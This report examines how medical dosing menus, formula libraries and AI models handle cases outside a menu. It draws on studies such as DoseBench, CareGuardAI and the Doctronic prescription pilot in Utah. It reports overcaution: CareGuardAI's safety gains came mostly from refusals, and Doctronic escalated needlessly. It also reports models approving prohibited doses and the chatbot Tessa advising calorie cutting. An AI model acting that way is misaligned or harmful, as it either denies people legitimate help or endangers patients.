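The adjustment made the tape slightly better for the few obese children and worse for all the others except those who were overweight. A service that judged the new edition by its results in a heavier population would have been badly misled. One easy safeguard is to build a trial menu from older records and measure the share of recent cases it misses. If that share is well above the Good-Turing estimate, the mix of cases has probably changed.

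### Are the uncovered cases the dangerous ones?

Coverage can look very different depending on what is counted. The 22 calculators of Ocampo Osorio and colleagues covered 40% of the cases only because the test had 55 calculations with equally many cases each. In practice, a few kinds make up most cases, so a short menu can cover a large share of them. That share may still exclude much of the harm. Coverage weighted by harm is:

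harm at stake in covered cases ÷ harm at stake in all cases

The harm at stake in a case is the extra harm expected if the menu has no suitable entry for it. Suppose a menu covers 98 of 100 cases. Each covered case has one unit of harm at stake, and each of the other two has 50. The menu covers 98% of the cases but only 49% (98 ÷ 198) of the harm at stake.

The claim that the cases a menu leaves out are the dangerous ones is most plausible when the dosing bands ignore conditions such as kidney injury and drug interactions, which are far more common among children in hospital. *Contraindicated drug–drug interactions and associated adverse drug reactions* (Laval, Goutelle and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitalised children as especially vulnerable because they take many drugs, often at doses extrapolated from adults. But a missing entry doesn't necessarily put the sickest children at the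 greatest risk. Specialists in intensive care monitor children closely and may catch a bad dose that would go unnoticed at home.

The claim is weaker for children outside the bands. A healthy 12-year-old who is too tall for the tape isn't in more danger than a shorter one, and one extra entry may be enough. That entry shouldn't automatically be the adult dose, because *The Broselow and Handtevy resuscitation tapes* (Lowe, Campwala and colleagues, 2016) found that American children too tall for the tapes don't, on average, weigh what adults do.

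Rare cases aren't always dangerous either. Only seven of the Michigan children got a drug for a fast heartbeat under the study's criteria, and crews had reported all seven as stable. Three returned to a normal rhythm after one dose, and the researchers found no apparent harm from the drugs. Crews never needed amiodarone, which the protocol also allowed, during the five years. Seven children are too few to show that such cases are safe, but their outcomes are a reason not to treat rarity as a measure of danger.

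Poor weight estimates may not lead to wrong doses as often as one would expect. In *Prevalence of Pediatric Medication Protocol Deviation by EMS Clinicians*, Butterbaugh, Spigner and colleagues (2026) found that 46.4% of 386 ambulance doses were more than 20% off the protocol, and four-fifths of those were too low. The size of the deviation was not significantly associated with the error in estimated weight. Of the 38 doses that may have been a standard tablet or a whole vial, 31 deviated by that much, compared with 148 of the other 348. The sample could have missed a modest association, but better weight bands alone would probably not correct most of the deviations.

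None of these studies compared outcomes for children with and without a suitable entry, so any weighting of gaps by harm is partly guesswork. Builders can still ask doctors to rate the likely harm from each known gap, then check whether adding a few entries would remove most of that harm. The ratings should account for how easily someone would notice each gap. A crew can see that a child is longer than the tape, but they may miss the gap for a child with failing kidneys because that child still fits a weight band.

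## How accurate answers composed at runtime are

A language model can attempt the cases that a menu leaves out, so how much those gaps matter depends partly on how often the model gets them right. The most useful evidence is a test that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues published in September 2026. They ran the same medical calculations through a library of hand-written formulas and through models that composed their own answers.

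### A library against a model's own program

The 1,100 cases cover 55 medical calculations, with 20 cases each. Each case has a patient note and a question, such as how fast the kidneys are clearing a waste product called creatinine. Answers with decimals must be within 5% of the test's answer, and whole numbers must match exactly. The researchers mainly used the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024.

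Each answer requires a formula, the right values from the note and some arithmetic. The methods differ in how much of this the model has to supply. "Covered" means the 440 cases the library has a formula for.

| Method | Formula | Values | 7B, covered | 7B, all | 32B, covered | 32B, all |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Library | Built in | Given | 100% | 40.0% | 100% | 40.0% |
| Library | Built in | Found by the model | 97.1% | 38.8% | 97.5% | 39.0% |
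| Model's program | Given | Given | 84.2% | 75.3% | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| Model's arithmetic | Given | Given | 83.6% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Model's arithmetic | Recalled | Given | 42.6% | 29.2% | 55.7% | 49.8% |
| Model's program | Recalled | Found by the model | 39.6% | 28.0% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

The library scored 100% partly because the researchers had checked it against the calculators that produced the test's answers. It is still about 97% accurate when the model has to find the values in the note, which is a more realistic test. With the larger model, 0.5% of the covered cases ended in a wrong answer, and in another 2% the library returned nothing.

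Accuracy depends most on whether the model is given the formula. The larger model's arithmetic was right in 83.5% of cases when it had the formula and the values, but in 49.8% when it had to recall the formula. In one case, the task was to calculate a woman's creatinine clearance, which doctors use to adjust doses for patients with weak kidneys. With the formula supplied, the smaller model's program used her ideal weight of 52.8 kg and correctly returned 41 mL a minute. Without it, the model's program used the same basic equation but with her actual weight of 61 kg. The result was 14% too high, which could lead a doctor to prescribe too much of a drug.

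The benefit of writing a program instead of doing the arithmetic in text is less certain than it would be with 1,100 independent cases. The 20 cases for each calculation tend to come out right or wrong together, because a model that misunderstands a formula usually does so every time. The confidence intervals therefore come from resampling whole calculations instead of single cases. Programs scored 3.3 points higher than arithmetic in text for the smaller model (95% interval −3.5 to 10.4) and 7.1 points higher for the larger one (0.5 to 14.6). The smaller model's interval includes zero, but resampling single cases would have made its gain look real too.

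Four calculations account for about half of the larger model's lead. Without them, the lead is 3.4 points and its interval includes zero. Three of the four involve logarithms or powers, which are easy for software but hard for a small model to work out in text.

### Using the library first

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also tried a combination, with the library for the calculations it covers and the model's program for the rest. When they supplied the correct values, this gave the best results of any method, 81.6% with the smaller model and 91.1% with the larger. The larger model's programs were right in 85.1% of the uncovered cases, so:

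40% × 100% + 60% × 85.1% = 91.1%

Using the library where it applies and the larger model's programs elsewhere is only about half a point better than using the larger model's programs for everything, because those programs were already right in 98.6% of the cases the library covers. The smaller model gained 6.3 points from the library. The combination's wrong answers all come from cases outside the library, where the larger model was wrong 14.6% of the time. The library alone would have left those cases blank, and whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

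The combination's accuracy fell to 51.6% with the smaller model and 60.9% with the larger when the model had to find the values itself and recall any formula the library lacked. A hospital that installed the library and these models without adding the missing formulas should expect accuracy closer to these figures than to 91%.

Newer models would probably do better, but the study can't show by how much. In tests of two other small models, writing programs lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 7.6 points and raised Phi-3.5-mini's by 4.2, though either difference could be due to chance. The library also covered the easier calculations. It included none of the scores that add up points from a table, and the larger model's plain arithmetic was right in 91.5% of the cases the library covered and 78.2% of the others. A hospital's own mix of cases would change both the library's coverage and the combined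 results.

### Errors that survive a correct formula

For each model, a researcher read 60 cases that it failed despite having both the formula and the values. Of the larger model's failures, 32 had wrong values or units, often because the program converted a number that was already in the right unit. Another 24 took a wrong branch, typically by using the row just above or below the correct one in a scoring table. The other 4 translated the formula incorrectly. The sorting involved some judgement, and the researcher was unsure about 8 of the 32.

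Paramedics make the same kinds of mistakes when they confuse pounds with kilograms or read the wrong weight band. A formula library prevents most of these mistakes because its author fixes the units and cutoffs once, but it can't prevent a wrong value from reaching the formula.

### Auditing the formulas

The researchers compared the 55 formula texts they had given the models with the test's worked solutions and found that 28 were wrong or incomplete. Ten of those could not have produced the test's answer. The text for converting opioids into an equivalent dose of morphine listed none of the eleven conversion factors. The researchers fixed the texts and ran the models again, so these errors do not affect the results above. A hospital collecting its own formulas will probably find errors too.

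A second audit asked whether the test's formulas are the ones that doctors should be using. One researcher compared all 55 with current guidelines and flagged 16:

| Concern | Calculations |
|--|--|
| A guideline has replaced the formula | 4 |
| Experts dispute a constant | 4 |
| The formula is unreliable for some uses | 4 |
| A newer version exists | 3 |
| American and European guidelines differ | 1 |

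The constant used to correct sodium for high blood sugar is disputed. For a patient with a glucose level of 600 mg/dL, the test's formula adds 0.024 × (600 − 100) = 12 to the measured sodium. An older formula, which many reference works still use, adds 0.016 × (600 − 100) = 8. A model that used the older formula would get no credit, although a doctor might well accept its answer.

The test also has the opposite, more serious problem of accepting outdated answers. In July 2023, the American transplant system replaced the score it used to rank patients waiting for a liver, but the test still counts the old score as correct. A library that reproduces the old score perfectly gets 100% on those cases, yet ranks every American patient by an outdated formula. Only six of the 55 calculations are meant for dosing, and four of those six are flagged. The 100% therefore shows that the library does what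 its developers intended, but someone still has to check whether they chose the right formula.

### Newer models and real doses

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, tested whether models can apply a dosing rule to a question written by an ordinary person. Their test, DoseBench, has 230 questions from adults about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. According to the product labels, the proposed dose is permitted in 74 cases and prohibited in 114. In the other 42, the question leaves out something necessary, such as the time of the last dose. The researchers asked eight models each question five times and took the most common answer. These five show the range:

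| Model | Correct | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognised |
|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |

Always answering "no" would be correct 49.6% of the time. GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra's mistakes were mostly cautious, such as calling a prohibited dose unclear. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day because the total was within the general daily limit of 4,000 mg, but it did not apply the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

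Some of the test's prohibited doses are debatable. The label for Extra Strength Tylenol allows 3,000 mg a day, so 3,500 mg counts as prohibited even though it is below the general limit. The researchers did not provide the labels in the main test. When they supplied the label facts, all eight models became more accurate, and GPT-5.6-terra rose to 67.0%. But it still approved 14.9% of prohibited doses, and it identified missing information less often. A checklist stopped GPT-5.4-mini from approving any prohibited dose, but the model then called so many clear cases unclear that its accuracy fell to 30.9%.

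Kousar and colleagues also tested a simple program that applies the labels' dosing rules. It found doses and times by searching each question for fixed patterns. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of them right. The main problem was probably extracting the doses and times, because people describe their doses in too many ways for fixed patterns to match. A language model that reads the question and passes the values to the program would probably do better, as it did with Ocampo Osorio and colleagues' library, but DoseBench did not include that combination.

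*What models leave out*

NOHARM, a test by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and a network called ARISE, covers whole treatment decisions instead of single doses. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers ran 1,100 clinical cases through each system and collected about 13,000 annotations from doctors. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test or treatment, made up 76.6% of the harmful errors. PPC Land's article on an earlier version put severe errors at up to 22% of cases. It also reported the same 76.6% for omissions, so that figure may come from older models.

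A table of doses does little to prevent omissions, because people look up a dose only after deciding to give the drug. A card that also works as a checklist may help, as Michigan's seems to have done by reminding crews to check blood sugar when a child is having a seizure.

NOHARM's rankings are disputed. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's system beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and that specialised medical systems generally did better than general-purpose ones. AMBOSS claims first place for its own product in *Independent benchmark* (2026). OpenEvidence's chief executive suggested to Fortune that Doximity had been allowed a second attempt. All three companies sell medical AI, so none is a neutral judge of the ranking.

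Doximity has also published research on doses, which found many errors in general-purpose models and better results from the company's own dose-checking tool, DoseCheck, according to *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026). *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes reliability as a major part of how Doximity competes, and a company's comparison of its own product with its rivals is weak evidence of how large the difference is. It is easier to believe that dangerous errors occur, because *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study by university researchers in which OpenEvidence's errors included a dangerously high dose.

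*Children's doses*

These results are hard to apply to children, whom DoseBench excludes. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (2025) tested 12 models, now outdated, across 19 branches of pediatrics. The best got over 90% of licensing-level questions right, but performance fell by 15% on more complex tasks. The test covers general knowledge and reasoning, which may not predict accuracy with doses. Hambrick and colleagues asked chatbots for antibiotic doses for two children with failing kidneys. The answers varied widely, but two patients are too few to give an error rate.

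A simple dosing test can also make a model look safer than it is. *Don't stop the heart* criticises a benchmark that tests potassium doses with a single rule, because real cases are more complex and a small error can cause a fatal heart rhythm. A realistic test for children would include an uncertain weight, a local protocol, a maximum dose and a drug that comes in more than one strength. The model would also have to give the volume, since many paramedics in Tennessee got the milligrams right but the millilitres wrong.

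### Checking an answer after the model has written it

An operator can let a model compose a dose and then check it before anyone uses it. The simplest check divides the dose by the patient's weight and blocks anything outside set limits:

lower limit ≤ dose ÷ weight ≤ upper limit

Suppose the limits for midazolam are 0.1 and 0.3 mg/kg. For a 15 kg child, the software accepts anything from 1.5 to 4.5 mg. If the recommended dose is 3 mg, it would block a tenfold overdose of 30 mg but allow a half dose of 1.5 mg.

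The software can also miss a large overdose if the weight is wrong. If someone enters a child's weight of 33 lb as 33 kg, the model calculates a dose of 6.6 mg. The software then divides 6.6 by 33 and gets the recommended 0.2 mg/kg, but the child receives 0.44 mg/kg. To catch this error, the system needs to check the weight against other information, such as the child's age or length.

Each limit catches only one kind of error. A check on the daily total would accept the two 2,000 mg doses of acetaminophen that GPT-4o-mini approved, whereas a check on single doses would block them. Neither would catch a wrong drug or a normal dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. Someone also has to set limits for every drug, so a range check is a kind of menu with its own gaps. But it is quicker to build than a table of doses, because one per-kilogram range can cover many weight bands.

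*A second model as reviewer*

A second model can look for errors that nobody has written a rule for. Suppose the first model gets 9% of answers wrong, and the reviewer flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

90 wrong: 72 flagged, 18 released

910 right: 91 flagged, 819 released

The share of released answers that are wrong falls from 9% to 2.2% (18 of 837). But a person has to review 163 flagged answers, more than half of which are right. The error rate falls less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

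Asking the same model again is a weaker check. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had each model write five programs per covered case and took the most common result, in a version of their test where the model had to remember the formula. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 43.5% for the smaller model but only from 57.6% to 57.7% for the larger. Showing the model the error message when a program failed made almost no difference. Repetition can correct random slips, but most of the larger model's mistakes were probably not random. When it had the formula and the values, it got 9.3% of cases wrong in all five runs.

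*What CareGuardAI's checks caught*

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, built a system that intervenes before and after a model answers a patient's question. A small model first sorts the question by risk and can ask for details such as age or pregnancy. Fixed rules turn the result into instructions, such as not to prescribe, and GPT-4o-mini writes an answer under those instructions. Another small model then gives the answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for medical danger and one for invented facts. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it asks for a new version, up to three times, and blocks the answer if none passes.

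On 466 deliberately risky questions, safety violations fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. The entire improvement came from the step before generation. The published percentages imply that violations fell from 92 to 13, and that 45 of the 79 avoided violations were on requests for a prescription. Appropriate refusals rose from 50.5% to 94.8% of answers to prescription requests, so much of the gain came from refusing.

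The scoring also favours refusals. One answer about aspirin in pregnancy was classed as unsafe because it counted as prescribing, even though it advises the patient to consult a healthcare provider and correctly adds that low-dose aspirin may be recommended for women at risk of pre-eclampsia. Referral is often reasonable for a patient with time to see a doctor, but for a paramedic who needs a dose immediately, a refusal would be another omission.

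After the first step, the system sent about one of the 466 answers back for changes and blocked six. The other 98.7% passed, but this figure is not an independent measure of safety because its scores came from the same reviewers that decided which answers to release.

A separate test of the fact-checking reviewer used 200 questions, each with a true and an invented answer. Invented answers received higher risk scores than true ones in about 77% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewer caught obvious inventions but was less sensitive to plausible ones. Wrong doses often look plausible, because an incorrect "4 mg" reads as naturally as the correct "3 mg".

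In one example, a parent asks what to give a child for a fever of 101°F, and the researchers inserted an answer with fixed doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen. The reviewers rejected it, which was reasonable because the question doesn't include the child's age or weight. The revised answer mentions that the right use depends on both and recommends seeing a professional. Asking for the weight and looking up the dose would have been more helpful.

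The whole process takes about 13.8 seconds per question, while Park Service medics needed 8 seconds to choose a midazolam dose with a tape. Stronger reviewers might catch more errors. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested models on 14 common types of prescription error and compared them with clinical pharmacists. Extra training brought a middling model close to the leading ones on short-answer questions, so checking for a defined list of errors may not require the largest model available.

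### How far better models close the gap

For calculations the library covers, its advantage was much smaller over the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models. With the formula and values supplied, the smaller model's programs were 15.8 points behind the library and the larger model's were 1.4 points behind. Most of the larger model's failures were programs that returned no valid answer, and its programs returned a wrong answer in only 0.2% of covered cases. Current models are far stronger than either, so poor arithmetic is probably no longer a good reason to prefer a library.

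The advantage of having a checked formula shrank much less. When the models had to remember the formula and find the values, the smaller model's programs were 57.5 points behind the library and the larger model's were 40 points behind. Newer models will remember more formulas, but they can't work out from general medical knowledge which midazolam dose a particular county has chosen, or that the county changed it last month. Somebody has to supply the current protocol. Once that person has written the rule down and checked it, ordinary software can run it, and the model only has to read the case.

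Models improve least consistently at recognising what they should not approve. In DoseBench, Qwen2.5's false approval rate fell from 28.9% for the smallest model to 14.0% for the middle one, then rose to 24.6% for the largest. GPT-5.6-terra, a much newer model, did no better than the middle Qwen2.5 model. The strongest current models may do better, but these results are a reason to measure false approvals separately instead of assuming that they fall as overall accuracy rises.

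As models improve, showing how safe they are also takes more test cases. By the same 3/n rule that applies to confidence thresholds, showing that a model errs less than once in 10,000 answers would take about 30,000 error-free cases, and a new version would need to be tested again. A pharmacist can instead check a short dosing formula line by line before anyone uses it, and the 28 faulty formula texts show that this check is necessary.

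## What happens when no entry fits

A newborn who weighs 2 kg is too light for a card whose smallest entry is for 3 kg. The outcome depends on whether anyone notices that no entry fits and on what the card's designers arranged for such cases.

### Noticing the gap

Software can recognise some off-menu cases without judgement, by checking whether the weight is within the card's range or the drug's name is on the list. But a child with failing kidneys still fits a weight band. The selector can reject that entry only if it has information about the child's kidneys and can recognise that they matter for this drug.

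A system that cannot answer "none of these" makes a forced choice in every off-menu case. The selector scores each entry, the software takes the highest score, and some entry always has the highest score. That score can also look reassuring. Suppose a selector judges four entries one at a time and gives them chances of 9.5%, 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1% of being the right one. Together that makes 10%, so there is a 90% chance that none of them is right. But selectors usually report each entry's share of the total:

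9.5 ÷ 10 = 95%

Dividing the scores by their total can lift the top entry past a 90% confidence threshold even when every score is low. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* includes a version in which models judged each option separately, but that version also divided the scores by their total. An operator who kept the original scores could treat a case as off-menu whenever all of them were low.

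A simpler remedy is to add "none of these" to the menu. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would choose such an option. They took 100 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning first.

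| Model | Correct with the right answer listed | Correct with "None of the other answers" |
|--|--|--|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 of 68 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (96%) | 54 of 68 (79%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 (81%) | 29 of 68 (43%) |

The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length, lost the least, though all six models are now old.

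Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models partly match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the case. They may be right, but the altered questions are also harder, because to choose "none" a model has to rule out every other option instead of just recognising the right one. Models may also have learned that exam questions nearly always list the right answer. Whatever the cause, adding a "none" entry to a menu does not ensure that the selector will choose it when nothing else fits.

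The October 2026 study repeated the test with 2,382 questions and 23 set-ups of decision models and open language models, and accuracy fell for 21 of them. Gemma4-31B dropped from 82.3% to 65.9%, and the newer version of Jev from 77.7% to 66.3%. Even on questions Jev had originally answered correctly, it picked a wrong option 29% of the time once the right one was removed. But the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and the study included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A strong current model allowed to reason first could do much better. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also reports that accuracy dropped substantially for all but one model when no listed answer was correct.

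These tests measure only how often a selector misses an off-menu case. Because "none" was the right answer to every altered question, a selector that always chose it would score 100%. GLiNER2.5-Decide, one of the two models whose accuracy rose in the October study, was also the weakest of the 23 on ordinary clinical questions, with 28.7% correct. Its accuracy may have risen because it chooses "none" a lot.

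In a second experiment from the same study, the researchers did count false alarms, by leaving the right answer in place and adding an option to abstain. Jev abstained in 4.4% of cases, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 76.8% to 77.3%. If every abstention had replaced a wrong answer, accuracy would have risen to about 80%. Kev-4B, a small open model, gained 4 points but abstained in almost a quarter of cases. Applying a threshold to Jev's own probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones far better than the abstain option did.

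The wording of the option can matter as well. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, maths problems without the correct answer listed. With five options, the model got 17% right when the last was "Something else" and 32% when it was "None of the above". With eleven options, the wording made almost no difference. Newer models are probably less sensitive to wording, but trying several versions takes little effort.

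Choosing "none" sparingly is reasonable, because most real cases have an entry. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 cases are off-menu, and a selector chooses "none" for two-thirds of those and 4% of the others, close to Jev's results in the two experiments. It sends 13 of the off-menu cases to a person and gives the other 7 an entry that doesn't fit. It also sends on 39 cases that had a suitable entry, so three-quarters of the cases that reach a person are false alarms. Making the selector choose "none" more often would catch some of the 7 but add to the 39. Fixed rules, such as refusing any weight below 3 kg, avoid this trade-off for the gaps that builders already know about.

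### Responding to an off-menu case

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|--|--|--|
| Nearest entry | An entry close enough for the difference not to matter | The patient gets a wrong dose that looks official |
| Abstention | Time, and somewhere else for the patient to go | The patient gets nothing |
| Escalation | An expert who is reachable and has the facts | Help comes late, or the expert misses what the selector missed |
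| Verified formula | A rule that holds for this patient, and software or a practised person to run it | Someone slips in the arithmetic, or the rule doesn't apply |
| Runtime generation | A capable model, and a check on its answer | The answer is plausible but wrong |

Giving the nearest entry is not always a mistake. When weight is the only mismatch, the error is easy to calculate:

error = entry's weight ÷ child's weight − 1

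A 40 kg child who gets the dose for 36 kg receives 10% too little, a smaller error than some children inside San Diego's bands receive. The 2 kg newborn who gets the dose for 3 kg receives 50% too much. Builders can calculate these errors beforehand and decide how far outside the bands an entry may be used. Uses within that limit then become part of the menu instead of forced choices. No such calculation exists for a missing drug or use, such as lidocaine to numb a bone when the menu lists it only for the heart.

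Abstaining does little harm when the patient can wait. Someone with a week's tablets left loses little if software declines to renew their prescription, provided it also gives them a way to reach a doctor. A child having a seizure can't wait, so a system for ambulance crews should rarely end with a refusal.

Escalation suits rare and complicated cases best, because a specialist can ask about things that aren't on the menu. It depends on ordinary arrangements such as a working phone line and a doctor on duty. The specialist also needs more information than the selector had. If a crew reports only a weight and a drug, the doctor on the phone has no reason to suspect kidney failure. Someone who approves dozens of needless referrals may also stop reading them closely.

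A dosing formula covers weights between and beyond a table's bands, and software can calculate it without arithmetic mistakes. But a formula that works for older children may not work for a 2 kg newborn, whose liver and kidneys clear many drugs more slowly. Users can see when a table has no entry for a patient, but a formula still produces a dose outside the range its builders checked, so they have to state that range.

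Runtime generation can respond to almost anything, but off-menu cases tend to be harder than average. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues' larger model got about one in seven of the calculations outside the library wrong, even when given the formula and values. A model's record at choosing entries is also a poor guide to how well it composes answers. In Fang and colleagues' study, seven models diagnosed skin conditions correctly 79.7% of the time with options and 44.3% without. Without options, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell 54 points on those cases but only 17 on general exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that models trained on medical data relied more on the options than general models did, and that options made small models look closer to large ones. An operator should test the fallback model without the menu, on the kinds of case the menu leaves out.

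### Infusion pumps and the easy way out

Hospital infusion pumps show how often people leave a menu when they can do so at any time. A smart pump's drug library can set soft or hard limits. If a nurse enters a rate outside a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override. It rejects any rate outside a hard limit. Neither kind of limit applies when a nurse bypasses the library and programs the pump by hand.

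In Souza and colleagues' data, nurses bypassed the library for only 3.9% of infusions, but that was about 534,000 infusions without the drug's limits.

That count doesn't measure harm, because a nurse can bypass the library and still enter the right rate by hand, or harm a patient by picking the wrong drug from the library. But a bypass removes a check that might catch a mistake. When staff in the newborn unit set a pump to 0.3 mL an hour instead of 0.03, an upper limit of 0.1 would have triggered a warning. With the library bypassed, the pump would run at ten times the prescribed rate without a warning.

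Removing the bypass would be worse, because a newborn may need an unlisted drug. A better design would keep some protection, for instance by asking for the patient's weight and applying a broad limit to any drug entered by hand.

### Do crews forget how to calculate?

If the fallback is a calculation by hand, someone has to be able to do it. Paramedics who always read doses off a card plausibly get worse at calculating them. The trials in Switzerland, Tennessee and Riyadh do not settle this, because they compared paramedics with and without an aid at one point in time. A proper test would take the card away from crews who had relied on it for years and compare them with crews who had never had one.

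A card may take away less practice in calculating doses than one would expect. In the Michigan records from before the state had its card, the average paramedic gave a child a drug other than albuterol about once every eight years. More than half of those doses were wrong, so the skill was already weak. A service that relies on calculation for children the card doesn't cover would have to maintain the skill through regular drills or give crews software that runs the formula.

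### Doctronic's list of 192 drugs

Since January 2026, Utah has let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state does not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract. The contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists 192 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. The AI may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

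The menu restricts only what the AI can do. The AI still composes its conversation with the patient at runtime, and that conversation is how it finds out whether a renewal fits. After checking the patient's identity and a photo of the label or bottle, the software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. The contract provides for several kinds of off-menu case:

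| Case | Response |
|--|--|
| The drug isn't on the list | The AI may not renew it |
| The software can't match the patient to the prescription | It declines and gives an email address for technical support |
| Records show a newer prescription with a different dose | A physician decides |
| The case is complex, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing harm | A physician decides |
| The patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician | A physician decides |

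Doctronic also sells video visits with physicians for $39, which patients can use if the software turns them away. A second Utah pilot, run by Legion, relies more on fixed rules. Its AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. By October 2026, the state also had pilots with Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

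The hard cases are those where the drug is on the list but no longer suits the patient. The American College of Physicians, in a letter about the pilot, warned that a refill request may be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. Metformin, for example, is on Doctronic's list, but doctors stop it when a patient's kidneys become too weak. Without a recent blood test, a patient may not know this has happened. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI policy office weighed whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal such a case.

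Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months, during which physicians reviewed every decision. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. For every 100 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|--|--|--|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 66 |
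| Renew | First reviewer wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Neither reviewer agreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

On these figures, the AI sent patients for needless physician review about four times as often as it renewed when it should not have. That is the better kind of error for a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians some of the 9 needless reviews, but some of the 19 patients who needed a review might also miss it.

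The 2 in 100 figure is probably too low. A second physician looked at a renewal only when the first had doubts, so second opinions could only reduce the number of objections. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI had failed to ask about a patient's kidneys, they would have had little reason to object. The sample is also small, since the first phase was meant to cover 250 patients and was still running after seven months. Even with no harmful renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%.

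In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That review is a good reason to think the first phase is safe, but in the later phases renewals go to the pharmacy before any physician sees them. After about three months, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. It rated the known disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

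### Tessa's generated replies

The chatbot Tessa shows what can go wrong when an operator fills a menu's gaps with generated text. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers had written its replies in advance for a prevention programme, but Cass, which ran the software, later added a feature that generated answers. In May 2023 users reported that Tessa had recommended counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer a day, which is dangerous advice for many people with eating disorders. The charity took it offline within days.

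The scripted version could not answer dieting questions freely, and a fixed reply that referred the user to a clinician would have been safer. The generated replies appeared under the same name as the scripted ones, so users could not tell which of them experts had checked. Any evidence that the scripted programme helped people no longer applied once some of the replies were generated. The charity was also closing its staffed helpline, which removed one obvious place to send people whose questions had no scripted answer.

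Doctronic's AI also generates text, but a badly worded question from it cannot put an unlisted drug on a prescription, whereas the text Tessa generated was the advice.

### Turning off-menu cases into entries

Each off-menu case that somebody notices can also help show what to add to the menu. A useful log records the details of the case, why no entry fitted, what the person or model did instead and how it turned out. The reason is easy to leave out. Souza and colleagues, for example, could count the infusions that bypassed the library, but could not tell whether a drug was missing or the nurse was in a hurry. If nurses tapped "drug not listed", "strength not listed" or "emergency" on the pump each time, the hospital would know which bypasses a longer library could prevent.

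Doctronic's contract requires the company to log every decision point and to send the state monthly counts of renewals, refusals and disagreements with physicians. The company also plans to lengthen its list. It left out all injected drugs to be cautious and hopes to add some later, including diabetes drugs.

Whether a logged case deserves an entry depends partly on how often it comes up. Suppose an entry takes B hours to write and check, lasts T years and needs M hours of upkeep a year, and each escalation it prevents saves H hours of an expert's time. The entry pays for itself if the number of cases a year is greater than:

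(B ÷ T + M) ÷ H

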